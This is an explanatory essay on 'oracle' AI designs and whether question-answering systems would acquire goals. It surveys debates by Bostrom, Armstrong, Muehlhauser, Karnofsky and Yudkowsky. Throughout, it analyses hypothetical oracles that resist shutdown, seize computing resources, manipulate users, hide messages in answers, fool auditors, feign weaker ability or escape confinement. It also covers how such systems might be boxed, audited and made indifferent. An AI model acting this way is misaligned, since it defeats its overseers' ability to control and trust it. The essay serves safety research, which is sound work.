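# Types of oracle AI, and whether an oracle would acquire goals about the world

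## What an oracle AI is, and the 2012 classification

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". People ask it a question, it returns text or a number, and they decide what to do with the answer. The idea comes from debates about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Such a machine could do great harm if it pursued the wrong aims, and an oracle looks like a way to use its intelligence without letting it act directly in the world. Computability theory uses the word "oracle" in an older, unrelated sense, for an imaginary black box that instantly solves a problem, even one that no computer can solve. A reader of the *Oracle* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, complained about the clash.

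The name seems to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits him without reservation, while Pablo's entry of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum qualifies the credit with "apparently". There is some evidence from December 2005, when Michael Wilson, a member of the SL4 mailing list, described building an "Oracle" as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in the email *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred option" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion, but he did not dispute that the proposal was his.

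### Why build a machine that only answers

Bostrom's email contains the basic argument. Anyone who builds a superintelligence that acts freely has to specify what kind of world it should bring about. The leading proposal at the time was that it should follow humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom thought it easier to specify the goal of answering questions under a few simple constraints. He suggested telling the AI to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and information sources, and to print it on ten pages. The owners could ask for a cancer drug, for a safe way to build a more ambitious AI, or for the consequences of a plan before anyone carried it out.

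He did not think this removed the danger. The builders would still need rules to stop the machine from converting everything in reach into computing hardware, and somebody would have to decide who may ask it questions and what they may ask. Wilson had also worried that if people ask an oracle for a plan and then follow it, the machine still reshapes the world through them.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, reached a similar conclusion by considering disagreements about values. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want their own values in an AI that acts on its own. If they wanted a safe oracle, Armstrong argued, they would all describe a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. The specification can therefore omit the contested values, which makes it much shorter. This holds only if "stays in its box" and "answers accurately"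 can be defined without relying on human values, and critics of oracles deny that they can.

The other attraction of an oracle was that it could be confined. It needs no robot arms or factory, so its owners can seal it in a shielded room and communicate with it through a text terminal. Armstrong thought this precaution worthwhile but weak, because text is enough to influence people. He cited role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. Five conversations between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they are a reason to doubt that a text channel is harmless. If confinement is not enough by itself, safety also depends heavily on what the system is trying to do.

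Yudkowsky (2008) reported in *Dreams of Friendliness* that people who proposed oracles usually began by saying that an AI which merely answers questions "wouldn't need any goals at all". He disagreed, arguing that finding good answers already takes a powerful search aimed at a narrow target. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that he still reconsidered the concept every year or so, asking how much safety it would provide, because Bostrom thought it might be important.

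Bostrom's oracle has a modest goal, while the oracle people usually describe at the outset has none, so an objection to one design may not apply to the other.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with other designs. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts on its own, possibly to pursue very long-term goals. For example, an oracle would describe a malaria vaccine when asked. A genie would manufacture the vaccine on command and then stop. A sovereign with a mandate to improve human health might start work on malaria without anyone mentioning it.

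The designs differ less in power than this suggests. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or write the program for a genie. A genie that is only told to answer questions is in practice an oracle. According to *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a summary of the chapter for a reading group, the designs differ in how engineers can try to control them. Engineers can confine an oracle. A genie is harder to confine because it has to act in the world to be useful, but they can still try to give it narrow ambitions. They can do neither with a sovereign.

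Oracles may not be the safest choice overall, because whoever controls an oracle or a genie gains enormous power. But Bostrom pointed out that designers could in principle build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence over the outcome.

Grace suggested that two separate scales lie behind these types: how far a system acts on its own preferences, and how much say humans continue to have in what it does. Oracles have no fixed position on the first scale, because an oracle may be a tool that pursues nothing or an agent under tight constraints. Arbital lists oracles as a subtype of genies, which assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether an oracle is a tool or an agent.

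Quillette (2024) applied Bostrom's labels to commercial products. It classed ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, as an oracle, and the custom versions released a year later, which users could link to actions, as genies. The labels fit what those products did, but Bostrom reserved "oracle" for systems that are superintelligent in every domain, and treated the pocket calculator as an oracle only in a very narrow sense.

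### The Singularity Institute and its tree of oracles

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a nonprofit that researched the risks of superintelligence. Its researchers wanted to work out how to build what Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI. In the full sense of the term, a Friendly AI shares human values completely. It foresees the consequences of its actions and weighs them as people would, so it avoids plans whose results people would reject.

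This ideal supplied a test for every more modest proposal. Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if it is as hard as building a general artificial intelligence. By analogy, Yudkowsky and his colleagues called a problem "FAI-complete" if solving it safely is as hard as building a Friendly AI. If building a safe oracle were FAI-complete, it would save no work, because a team able to do it could build a Friendly AI instead.

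Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, applied the test to oracles in March 2012, in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, drew on an old draft by the researcher Daniel Dewey, and on conversations with Dewey and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The post is short and most of its definitions are informal. Its tree looks like this:

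- Oracle AI
  - With goals
    - True Oracle: a goal-seeking AI whose goal is to answer questions.
  - Without goals ("Oracular non-AIs")
    - Advisor: takes data about the world and computes what we ought to do.
    - Question-Answerer: takes data and a question, and computes the answer.
    - Predictor: takes data and returns a probability distribution over future data, in other words the possible future observations with a probability for each.

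The label "non-AI" reflects a narrow use of the term "AI" to mean systems that seek goals. By this definition, a machine without goals is a very smart calculator, however impressive its output. The branches overlap, since an Advisor is close to a Question-Answerer that always receives the same question.

Bostrom classifies systems by what they may do, whereas Muehlhauser mainly divides them by whether they have a goal. He argued that the types without goals are less safe than that description suggests. In his view, Advisors are FAI-complete, and many answers from a Question-Answerer are unsafe unless it can also do an Advisor's job. He also claimed that even a sufficiently powerful Predictor would have an implicit goal that the world should match its forecasts. By contrast, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper on the proposed Scientist AI, argues that a predictor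 can be both accurate and safe.

### What "the oracle has a goal" can mean

People who argue over whether an oracle "has a goal" often mean different things by the phrase. A computer program that publishes a weather forecast every morning can serve as an example.

An oracle's engineers may have programmed it to keep its errors over the year as small as possible, and given it the ability to plan towards that end. It then has a goal in the plainest sense, which anyone who can read the code can find. The goal may still lead to behaviour that the engineers did not foresee. For example, the oracle could reduce its errors by encouraging users to ask about deserts, where the weather seldom changes. The True Oracle of the 2012 tree has a goal of this kind.

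A program may also steer, which means that it chooses among possible answers according to what each would cause in the world. It can do this even if nobody designed it to. The engineers may have asked only for the chance of heavy snow, but the method of calculation, or the training, might have produced a program that compares what people would do after a forecast of 20% with what they would do after 60%, and picks its number on that basis. Such a program has an implicit goal. The goal would not appear in any line of code, and the engineers could discover it only by studying how the forecasts depend on their consequences.

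A program can also have effects that nothing in it selects. A forecast of sunshine can send thousands of people to the beach, but the program calculates the forecast from pressure and temperature readings and would publish the same one if nobody went. The fact that forecasts influence crowds therefore does not show that the program aims to influence them.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

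Much of what people would ask an oracle about depends on the forecast, unlike sunshine. Suppose a storm is coming and the program has to publish the chance that the town's shops will run out of bottled water. If it publishes a figure below 50%, people stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 50% or more, they rush to the shops and the chance is 90%.

The reaction function f(p) gives the probability of the event once the program has announced the forecast p. This town has two fixed points, or self-fulfilling forecasts, which are forecasts that are correct once announced, so that f(p) = p.

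| Announced forecast p | Chance after the announcement, f(p) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | No |
| 60% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

A program that announces 30% will be wrong, however good its data. To forecast accurately, it has to account for its own influence, much as it would account for the wind. But two forecasts would each be accurate, one with full shelves and one with empty shelves, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it gives.

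Whether the program steers depends on how it arrives at a fixed point. It would be steering if it announced 90% because a rush would follow. It would not be steering if it started from a guess of 30%, based on earlier storms, calculated that announcing 30% would lead to 10%, and moved to 10%, where the number stops changing. The shelves would stay full, but the program would never have compared full shelves with empty ones. It would also not be steering if it found both fixed points and tossed a coin, because it would not favour either outcome.

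Engineers who reward a program for accurate forecasts need a reward that does not encourage exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average for an honest report, provided that the report does not affect the event. A common version is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a sell-out and 0 otherwise. If the chance of a sell-out were 10% whatever the program announced, the honest forecast of 10% would have an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for a forecast of 30% and 0.10 for a forecast of 0%.

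The proviso fails in the town where shoppers react. Announcing 10% and announcing 90% both incur an average penalty of 0.09, so the rule favours neither, but they tie only because of the numbers in this example. If a rush made a sell-out certain, announcing 100% would incur no penalty, and a rule meant to reward honesty would favour the forecast that causes the sell-out.

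## An oracle whose goal is to answer questions

In the 2012 tree, the True Oracle is the type of oracle that builders deliberately give a goal. Its critics expect it to interfere with the world, even though its goal is only to answer questions.

### Whether answering already requires a goal

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". To answer hard questions, it has to plan what information to gather, work out what matters in it, and pick one answer from all the text it could print. To reach superintelligence by improving its own code, it also has to find changes that work. A computer with random memory contents would almost never do any of this, so something must push the system towards the few arrangements that succeed. Yudkowsky called this push "optimization pressure". He did not mind if people refused to call it a goal, as long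 as they accepted that it existed and was strong.

In his view, people overlook the pressure because answering feels effortless to them. Someone who tells a stranger the time does not notice wanting anything, but the reply depends on a brain shaped by evolution, a watch somebody designed, and the skill of turning one's head, learned in infancy. People then picture the machine as a mind like their own and imagine that it could answer without any of these.

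The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong has a shorter version of the argument. An oracle could believe many things, only a few of them correct, so some process must select the correct ones. The entry describes this process as having the goal of selecting correct beliefs. This goal is about the oracle's beliefs and includes no preference about what the world should be like.

A program that finds the prime factors of a 100-digit number illustrates the difference. It applies strong selection, rejecting a vast number of candidates and keeping the few that work, but it succeeds when certain numbers multiply to give another number. It has no representation of a second computer and could not plan to take one over. For its search to become a goal about the world, the program would need a model of the world that included its own hardware and outputs. It would also have to compare outputs by their predicted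 effects in the world, and its measure of success would have to reward it for succeeding through those effects.

A commenter named Vladimir suggested a similar condition in the discussion under *Dreams of Friendliness*. He first argued that assembling accurate beliefs is a goal like any other and leads to the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. He then wondered why an ordinary PC running a complicated algorithm is as harmless as a rock, while some AIs might try to compute outside their box. He guessed that the danger begins when a system models its own hardware and the surrounding world as parts of the same computation, because using matter outside the box then becomes another way to run the algorithm.

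Another commenter, Shane, proposed an oracle that he thought would have no goals. It would take in data, update a huge probability distribution and halt, and people would look up the probabilities they wanted. He compared it to GZIP, a common program for compressing files, since a program that compresses data well must also predict it well. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would have to run models of whatever people asked about. If somebody asked what a typical hostile AI would do, the machine might run one, and its output might manipulate the reader. He added that a search through all possible compression programs might settle on one that contained a self-improving AI, because it predicted well.

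Shane accepted that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, but his own machine would be more limited. It would be an advanced form of context tree weighting, which predicts each symbol from the symbols just before it. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, because a machine that could not would fall well short of an oracle. Shane thought it probably could not in its basic form, but suggested that it might still make a lot of money on the financial markets.

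Yudkowsky's examples show how an open-ended search could come across a dangerous program, but not that searching for good predictions is itself an attempt to change the world. A later commenter made a similar point with an analogy from electronics. Engineers can build any digital circuit entirely from NOR gates or entirely from NAND gates, so the fact that a circuit could be built from NOR gates doesn't mean it contains any. Similarly, engineers may be able to build a question-answerer out of a goal-seeking machine, but that doesn't mean every question-answerer contains one.

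A True Oracle pursues a goal by definition, so we don't need to infer one from the search. A superintelligent planner would also know about its own hardware and its users. The remaining question is which plans would best serve its goal.

### How a goal of answering produces other goals

Suppose engineers build an oracle whose goal is to give as many correct answers as possible. It receives ten questions a day and gets 80% of them right, which comes to 2,920 correct answers a year.

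More computing power would help. If extra processors raised the oracle's accuracy to 95%, it could expect about 3,470 correct answers, so a plan that obtains them beats one that does not. The goal does not distinguish between renting the processors and taking them by force. A commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* cited Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives" for the general rule that optimising systems tend to acquire resources because resources help them optimise.

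The oracle would get even more answers right if the questions were easier. If users asked only simple arithmetic questions, it might get 99% right, or about 3,610 answers. It could steer users toward easier questions by giving dull or confusing replies to difficult ones.

A planner can make an answer correct by improving the answer or by changing the world to match it. Making the world simpler would make even hard questions easier to answer. Suppose people ask an oracle how many cars will cross a bridge tomorrow. The number depends on thousands of separate decisions, but if the bridge were closed, it would be zero. An oracle that could get the bridge closed would therefore have a reliable way to answer correctly.

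If there is a 10% chance that the oracle's owners will switch it off halfway through the year, it can expect to lose 146 correct answers. It therefore has that much to gain by preventing the shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. In the discussion under *Dreams of Friendliness*, one commenter doubted that an oracle would care if a rival's army of robots overran its owners. Another replied that this depends on its goal. If the oracle valued the number of its verified predictions, it would have a strong reason to stop the robots, because they might recycle it for parts.

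So far, the number of questions from human users has limited the score to 3,650 answers a year. To do better, the oracle needs more questions, and its goal does not require them to come from people. The questioner needing the fewest resources would be a tiny program that asks something trivial and registers the reply. Yudkowsky described the result as a universe "tiled with tiny users asking tiny questions". He offered it as an example of how a naive design could fail, and it applies to a goal that simply counts correct answers.

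Other versions of the goal would favour fewer of these plans:

| What the goal counts | More computing power | Easier questions | A simpler world | Avoiding shutdown | Manufactured users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of correct answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of answers that are correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if later answers would raise the share | Yes, if they ask easy questions |
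| Whether the present answer is correct | Yes, if it arrives in time | No | Yes, if the answer can affect the outcome | Only until the oracle has answered | No |

Bostrom's 2005 suggestion belongs in the bottom row, and its limits on time and circuits also rule out extra computing power. It is hard to define these limits so that a very capable planner cannot satisfy them in an unintended way.

Armstrong described this difficulty in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. A rule that keeps "the oracle" in its box has to cover exact copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and separate programs that together behave like it. The rule must allow waste heat to leave the box but forbid a laser beam. Armstrong also imagined a machine that would accept painlessly killing someone for some other benefit if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. If the machine could redefine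 its units of time, a microsecond might become a thousand years. Or it might discover a new theory of physics in which electrons do not exist and conclude that rules about electrons no longer apply.

A blanket ban on side effects, which some people hope would avoid these problems, would give an oracle no basis for ranking its options. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky considered a goal that assigns an infinite penalty to any effect on the world other than through answers. Every option would carry that penalty, because even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by tiny distances, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. The designers would therefore have to specify which effects count. Yudkowsky argued that giving an oracle the intended goal is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", not that nobody could build one.

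### The claim that a safe oracle needs all human values

Muehlhauser went further and argued that the True Oracle is FAI-complete. He gave examples of goals that people propose, such as "answer all questions" and "have no other effect on the outside world", and listed nine prohibitions that a designer would need to add. The oracle must not coerce or threaten people, take resources by force, or manipulate people into wanting to help it compute. It must not trick the user into asking easy questions, ask itself questions, or create a substitute user who asks easy ones. It must also not resist shutdown, hypnotise the user into reporting satisfaction, or drastically simplify the world to make prediction easier. Muehlhauser called the complete list "virtually endless".

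His argument, with the unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. A True Oracle acts on the world through its answers, and it chooses them to serve its goal.
2. A superintelligent oracle could have large effects even through a narrow channel.
3. If the goal leaves out something that people value, the oracle may favour a plan that destroys it.
4. People value so many things that no list of exceptions would protect them all.
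5. The goal must therefore contain a full specification of human values.
6. A team that could write this specification could build a Friendly AI instead.

The fifth step is the weak one. Muehlhauser first wrote that the oracle is safe only if its goal is "fully compatible with human values", and then that the goal must "contain a full specification" of them, which is a much stronger requirement. A goal is compatible with human values if a machine can pursue it without damaging what people care about. For example, the goal of multiplying 17 by 23 and then halting is compatible with human values but doesn't specify any of them.

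To complete his argument, Muehlhauser would have to show that every useful goal of answering questions gives the machine a reason to do damage unless the goal includes everything people value. His nine prohibitions show only that designers who start with an open-ended goal and forbid its bad consequences one at a time are likely to miss some. Designers could instead limit the goal to answering the present question. The oracle would then have no reason to look for easier questions, to create new users or, once it has answered, to resist shutdown, so this one change would replace several of the prohibitions.

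Muehlhauser's conclusion is more plausible for an oracle that accepts any question in ordinary English. Some of the goals he listed tell the oracle to interpret questions as people would wish, so it needs to know what they value. If someone asks how to eliminate cancer, the oracle has to know that a method that kills the patient does not count. *Dreams of Friendliness* gives the extreme case, in which someone asks for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. An oracle able to answer that correctly would indeed be FAI-complete. An oracle that only predicts how proteins fold could not answer it but might still be useful.

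### Replies to the claim

In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, Stuart Armstrong objected that some motivations are safe in a confined oracle but unsafe in a free AI. His example, which he admitted was ridiculous, was a machine that stays in its box and is friendly while inside, but does whatever it likes once it is out. The example still refutes the idea that a motivation has to be safe for a free AI in order to be safe for an oracle. It does not show that an oracle can manage without human values, because the machine has to be "friendly" inside the box and the example leaves that word undefined.

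Armstrong agreed that an oracle with an unlimited channel and no constraints on its motives would be extremely dangerous. His stronger point was that "the case has yet to be made" for the claim that every combination of physical and motivational constraints would fail unless the machine also had the full range of human values.

The dispute has since spread from oracles to AI in general. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is partly a critique of a central argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The paper describes a hope of making powerful AI safe by controlling both its motivations and the options available to it. Armstrong had the same combination in mind for oracles, because a motive that is dangerous in a machine with many options may do little harm in one with few.

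Another commenter under Muehlhauser's post questioned the second step of his argument, that a narrow channel offers little protection, and thought that limiting the output to a few bits without a timestamp might be enough. An oracle that prints one yes or no can choose between only two courses of events, and if its owners have prepared for both, its motives matter much less. The timestamp matters because the timing of a reply also carries information. An oracle that can choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments to reply gains about ten extra bits.

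The protection weakens as people ask more questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". After ten questions, it has chosen one of 59,049 possible sequences of answers, which could carry a hidden message. Armstrong also warned that the answers could push human development in a particular direction, even if they contained no hidden message.

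The commenter who defended narrow channels still favoured caution, and called Muehlhauser's reasoning a "bad argument for the right policy". Better arguments for caution are that nobody knows how narrow the channel has to be, and that the operators might widen it or relax other precautions to make the oracle more useful. The machine might also pretend to be less capable than it is. Even if one team confined its oracle successfully, the technology would exist, and an AI might escape on some other occasion.

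### How Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judged the design

The peer-reviewed version of *Thinking inside the box* appeared in *Minds and Machines* in June 2012, about three months after Muehlhauser's post. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". They did not expect intelligence to produce good motives. They also noted that an AI with a randomly chosen motivation would disregard most of what people want, because people have many preferences and want all of them satisfied to some extent.

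*Thinking inside the box* uses "friendliness" more loosely than Yudkowsky did, to cover any constraint on behaviour or motivation that keeps a superintelligent system from harming people, deliberately or by accident. Under this definition, a safe oracle has to be friendly, but only because the word means little more than "safe". This doesn't show whether the oracle's goal must contain every human value.

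Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sees most of the room for improvement in the oracle's motives rather than in physical confinement. Armstrong described the task as "reverse ethics". People know roughly what they want the machine to do: stay in its box, tell the truth and not plot against them. They then have to find motives that would produce this behaviour and check that the machine has them.

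Engineers need different methods to find such motives and to check them. They can reward the oracle for good behaviour and let it learn ideas that nobody knows how to write down, but it is then hard to tell what it has learned, especially once it moves from training to real use. This training also teaches the oracle to study the people who give the rewards, which prepares it to manipulate them. The alternative is to write a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each outcome. Engineers can check more easily that a machine follows a written formula, but it is much harder to write one that makes the machine safe.

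Armstrong called a safe oracle "strictly easier" than a safe autonomous AI, because groups with rival values would agree on what the oracle should do. But he also wrote that the friendliness problem is "not much simpler" for an oracle, and that a team able to design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI too. These judgements seem to conflict, but they are consistent if the first is about describing the behaviour and the second is about writing a utility function that is certain to produce it, since that function may be very complicated even if good behaviour can be described briefly.

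For this reason, Armstrong put more hope in partial measures that work together. Designers could make the oracle discount the future steeply. If the value of a correct answer halves each day, an answer ten days away is worth about a thousandth of one today, so the oracle has much less reason to pursue long schemes to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Designers could also use "utility indifference", Armstrong's name for adjusting the utility function so that a chosen event doesn't change its value. The event might be the explosion of a charge around the machine, or the effect of an answer on the people who read it. An oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people would have no reason to choose answers for that effect.

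Owners could also test the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve given enough time, and thoroughly checking about a thousand of the answers. The owners would choose which ones to check at random, after the oracle has replied, because an oracle that could identify the test questions might behave well only on those. This would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, but it would rule out questions beyond human ability, where a superintelligence would be most valuable.

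An oracle might also be safer because its mistakes do less damage. One commenter under Muehlhauser's post imagined a father who had become enormously more intelligent and whose hopes for his child differed a little from the child's own. The commenter would rather consider the father's advice carefully than give him complete power. A commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* suggested asking a friendly oracle to review the design of a free AI, since a bug that would be catastrophic in the free AI might be survivable in the oracle. Both suggestions assume that the oracle's values are already nearly right and that people can recognise bad advice. Yudkowsky thought the best oracle would be one whose builders had skipped none of the hard problems of Friendly AI.

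## Advisors and Question-Answerers without goals

The other branch of the 2012 tree contains systems that, by Muehlhauser's definition, neither seek goals nor have any part that does. He admitted that this definition covers very different machines and that nobody had formally specified many of them, so his case against them is informal.

### The Advisor

Muehlhauser gave two reasons why it is FAI-complete to build an Advisor, a machine that answers only the question "what ought we (or I) to do?" First, a machine can only compute an answer to a precise question, and making this one precise requires either a complete formal statement of human values or a formal method for finding them. Second, the machine needs a full theory of instrumental decision-making, an account of how to choose the best means to an end.

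Suppose a town council asks an Advisor whether to spend £10 million on a hospital ward, flood defences that the town may never need, or a tax cut. The Advisor needs an account of values to weigh lives against money, and a theory of decisions to allow for the chance that no flood comes. A Friendly AI would also need both, so a team that had them could build a machine that carries out the advice instead of printing it.

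This is a good argument about how much the builders have to know, but it is no reason to think the machine would have a motive. An Advisor could compute excellent advice and have no preference about whether anyone follows it.

One commenter under the post suggested asking less of the machine. People could write down their best formula for what they value, give the machine three options, and ask which best satisfies it. For example, the council might ask which project would prevent the most deaths over 20 years. The machine would then need only the theory of decisions, but its answer would not account for anything the formula leaves out, such as the families who lose their homes to the flood defences. The commenter doubted that people could do this indefinitely, but thought a careful sequence of such questions could achieve a lot.

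Another commenter pointed out that a question can contain a goal. If somebody asks "What would Cthulhu do?", referring to the monstrous god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the machine has to work out plans that serve Cthulhu's aims, even if it has none of its own. Working out a plan is not the same as adopting it, since a historian can reconstruct Napoleon's plans without wanting to conquer Europe. But if the machine prints the text that Cthulhu would choose to show the reader, instead of describing what Cthulhu would do, that text may be an attempt to manipulate the reader.

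### Putting the Advisor's question to a Question-Answerer

Muehlhauser assessed how hard it would be to build a Question-Answerer by supposing that we ask it what we ought to do. If it can answer, it does an Advisor's job and is just as hard to build. If it cannot, Muehlhauser wrote, "many of its answers are radically unsafe", because it will recommend actions without taking into account the values that make an action safe.

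The second half of this argument is too broad. A machine that cannot say what we ought to do lacks one kind of knowledge, but that does not make its other answers harmful. People can't learn from a railway timetable whether to take a job in another city, but its departure times are still correct. The argument applies only when people ask for a plan and carry it out without judging it for themselves.

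A commenter made this objection in *Can someone help me understand why a non-Friendly Question-Answerer is a bad idea?* The commenter accepted that the machine could not tell its users whether something was safe, but argued that without goals it "wouldn't try to persuade me that anything is safe". The commenter said its users would look up answers and then decide what to do, as people already do with other tools. The commenter asked for an example of a disaster involving such a machine, and later added that the example had to be more plausible than the same story with a human expert in the machine's place.

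### A recipe that turns out to be harmful

Someone replied that a user might ask for a cake recipe and receive a recipe for "gray goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume everything around them. Others extended the joke, suggesting that the recipe might look like one for cake, or might produce a real cake that later turned into goo.

This can happen when the machine misreads the question and finds an answer that fits the words but breaks an assumption the user never thought to state. Nobody would fall for a cancer cure that kills the patient. A commenter who raised a case of this kind admitted that it was harder to think of one people would fall for, but suspected that treatments that alter the mind might qualify.

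The original objector answered that governments already test new drugs and even children's toys. A hostile AI could try to get a dangerous product through the tests, but a Question-Answerer would get one through only by accident. The objector thought a well-meaning but not fully competent human would be about as likely to make the same mistake.

This comparison may understate the effect of a powerful search. Suppose that out of a billion possible treatments, 10 are safe and effective, while 90 pass every test but cause harm years later. A program that tests them in random order and returns the first to pass is nine times as likely to return a harmful treatment as a safe one. A human team that could try only a thousand candidates would almost certainly find none of the hundred. The program can return a harmful treatment without having a goal of deceiving its users, because they asked for something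 that passes the tests, and the tests were an imperfect measure of what they wanted.

A recipe can also do harm because it is correct and the user wanted it. One commenter distinguished answers that are unsafe "in the sense in which any new human knowledge is unsafe" from answers that carry the special risks of a hostile AI, and considered the second kind much more dangerous, but knowledge alone could still do great damage. Another commenter observed that it takes more than ten years to become an expert in most fields, and few people will spend that long on something evil. Someone who had built a Question-Answerer for good purposes could misuse it in a moment of temptation.

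A machine that disguised the recipe to achieve some result would be steering events. The objector is right that a system without goals would not do this, so the objection answers the fear of manipulation but not the other dangers.

The distinction affects which precautions would help. A reader of Muehlhauser's post asked what would change if the machine gave a detailed rationale for every answer. Someone replied with the example of asking for a microbe that makes healthy bacon. The machine could supply the genome and a document about how well the microbe makes bacon, but the user might still wonder what else the microbe does. It could also list every design it had considered, but no human could check them all.

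The reader then suggested a separate "auditor", a simpler program that would read the machine's logs and answer questions about its reasoning. The other commenter feared that a clever machine might arrange its reasoning to deceive the auditor. That would be a serious problem if the machine were steering toward a goal, but if it had only misread the question, the logs would accurately record the mistake and an auditor would have a fair chance of finding it.

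### Karnofsky's tool AI

Muehlhauser also objected that even if people found safe uses for a Question-Answerer, they would still face the "non-negligible challenge" of building it without any goal-seeking techniques.

Two months later, in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued in a long critique of the Singularity Institute that ordinary software already showed how to do it. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. A LessWrong member reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores each possible route by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program gains nothing by tricking the driver.

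Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a human, including the likely consequences and the alternatives that scored well. He considered it a "category error" to describe a tool as wanting something, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can make the program display the result instead of carrying out the action.

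He distinguished this from the oracles he had read about, which he took to be either hostile machines in a box or machines carefully designed to have the goal of being helpful. A tool has no goals to restrain or design. It resembles Muehlhauser's Question-Answerer but doesn't quite meet the strict definition, because one of its parts searches for the action that scores highest.

Karnofsky also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data would report what to collect and why, rather than collect it itself. It could even help improve its own design, in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

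In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, he had sketched the program in a few lines of code:

1. Turn the user's request into a formula that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with its predicted consequences.

A commenter on the repost noticed that the second step is ambiguous. The program could predict what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program prints it. Suppose a journey takes 40 minutes on the main road, but one driver could do it in 25 on an empty side road. If the program recommends the side road to everybody who asks, that road fills up and the journey may take an hour.

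The second prediction is more useful to the drivers, but it requires the program to evaluate its own output as one of the causes. A program that scores its possible messages by their results can give a misleading message a high score if people's response to it would raise that score. Scoring only the actions themselves removes this incentive to mislead.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky within three months. He called the proposal a "planning Oracle" and argued that it sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English rather than in mathematics. The sketch left out how the system would understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan, and explain that plan.

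Finding a plan is harder than it looks in the code, because no machine can examine every possible action. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. A machine that planned better than humans would have to do original research of this kind and write its own programs. It would return a good plan rather than the best one, and which plan it returned would depend on details of its search as well as on the user's wishes.

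The explanation worried him more. If the machine's answer is that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, humans may be unable to check even how the protein folds. After a dozen such answers, the designers would want to require that people can understand the plan. Stated formally, this might become an instruction to bring the user's beliefs about the consequences closer to what will really happen. The machine would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user's mind.

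He adapted an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is near and unavoidable, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the report was accurate. Rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs would allow the machine to tell useful lies, and rewarding happiness would encourage it to recommend drugs.

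These failures all depend on a machine that chooses its explanation by predicting the reader's reaction. Karnofsky's tool could instead display every plan in the same fixed format, as Google Maps does, regardless of what the user would then believe. With a fixed format, however, people may not understand a complicated plan well enough to judge it. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and his argument is strongest as a warning that designers may make a tool steer its users while trying to make it easier to use.

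### Whether a planner can appear by itself

In another discussion, Bur considered an AI with general intelligence and a model of the world that includes its own possible outputs and how humans would respond to them. He thought it obvious that such an AI would manipulate people whenever this gave better expected results.

A commenter replied that Bur had assumed the point in dispute. In the commenter's view, some systems only draw inferences from what they know, while planners also have a free choice to make and a standard for making it. A system that only draws inferences could predict how people would react to each of its possible answers and still have no standard for ranking one reaction as "better". The commenter said a planning module does not arise "magically in an AI that doesn't have one".

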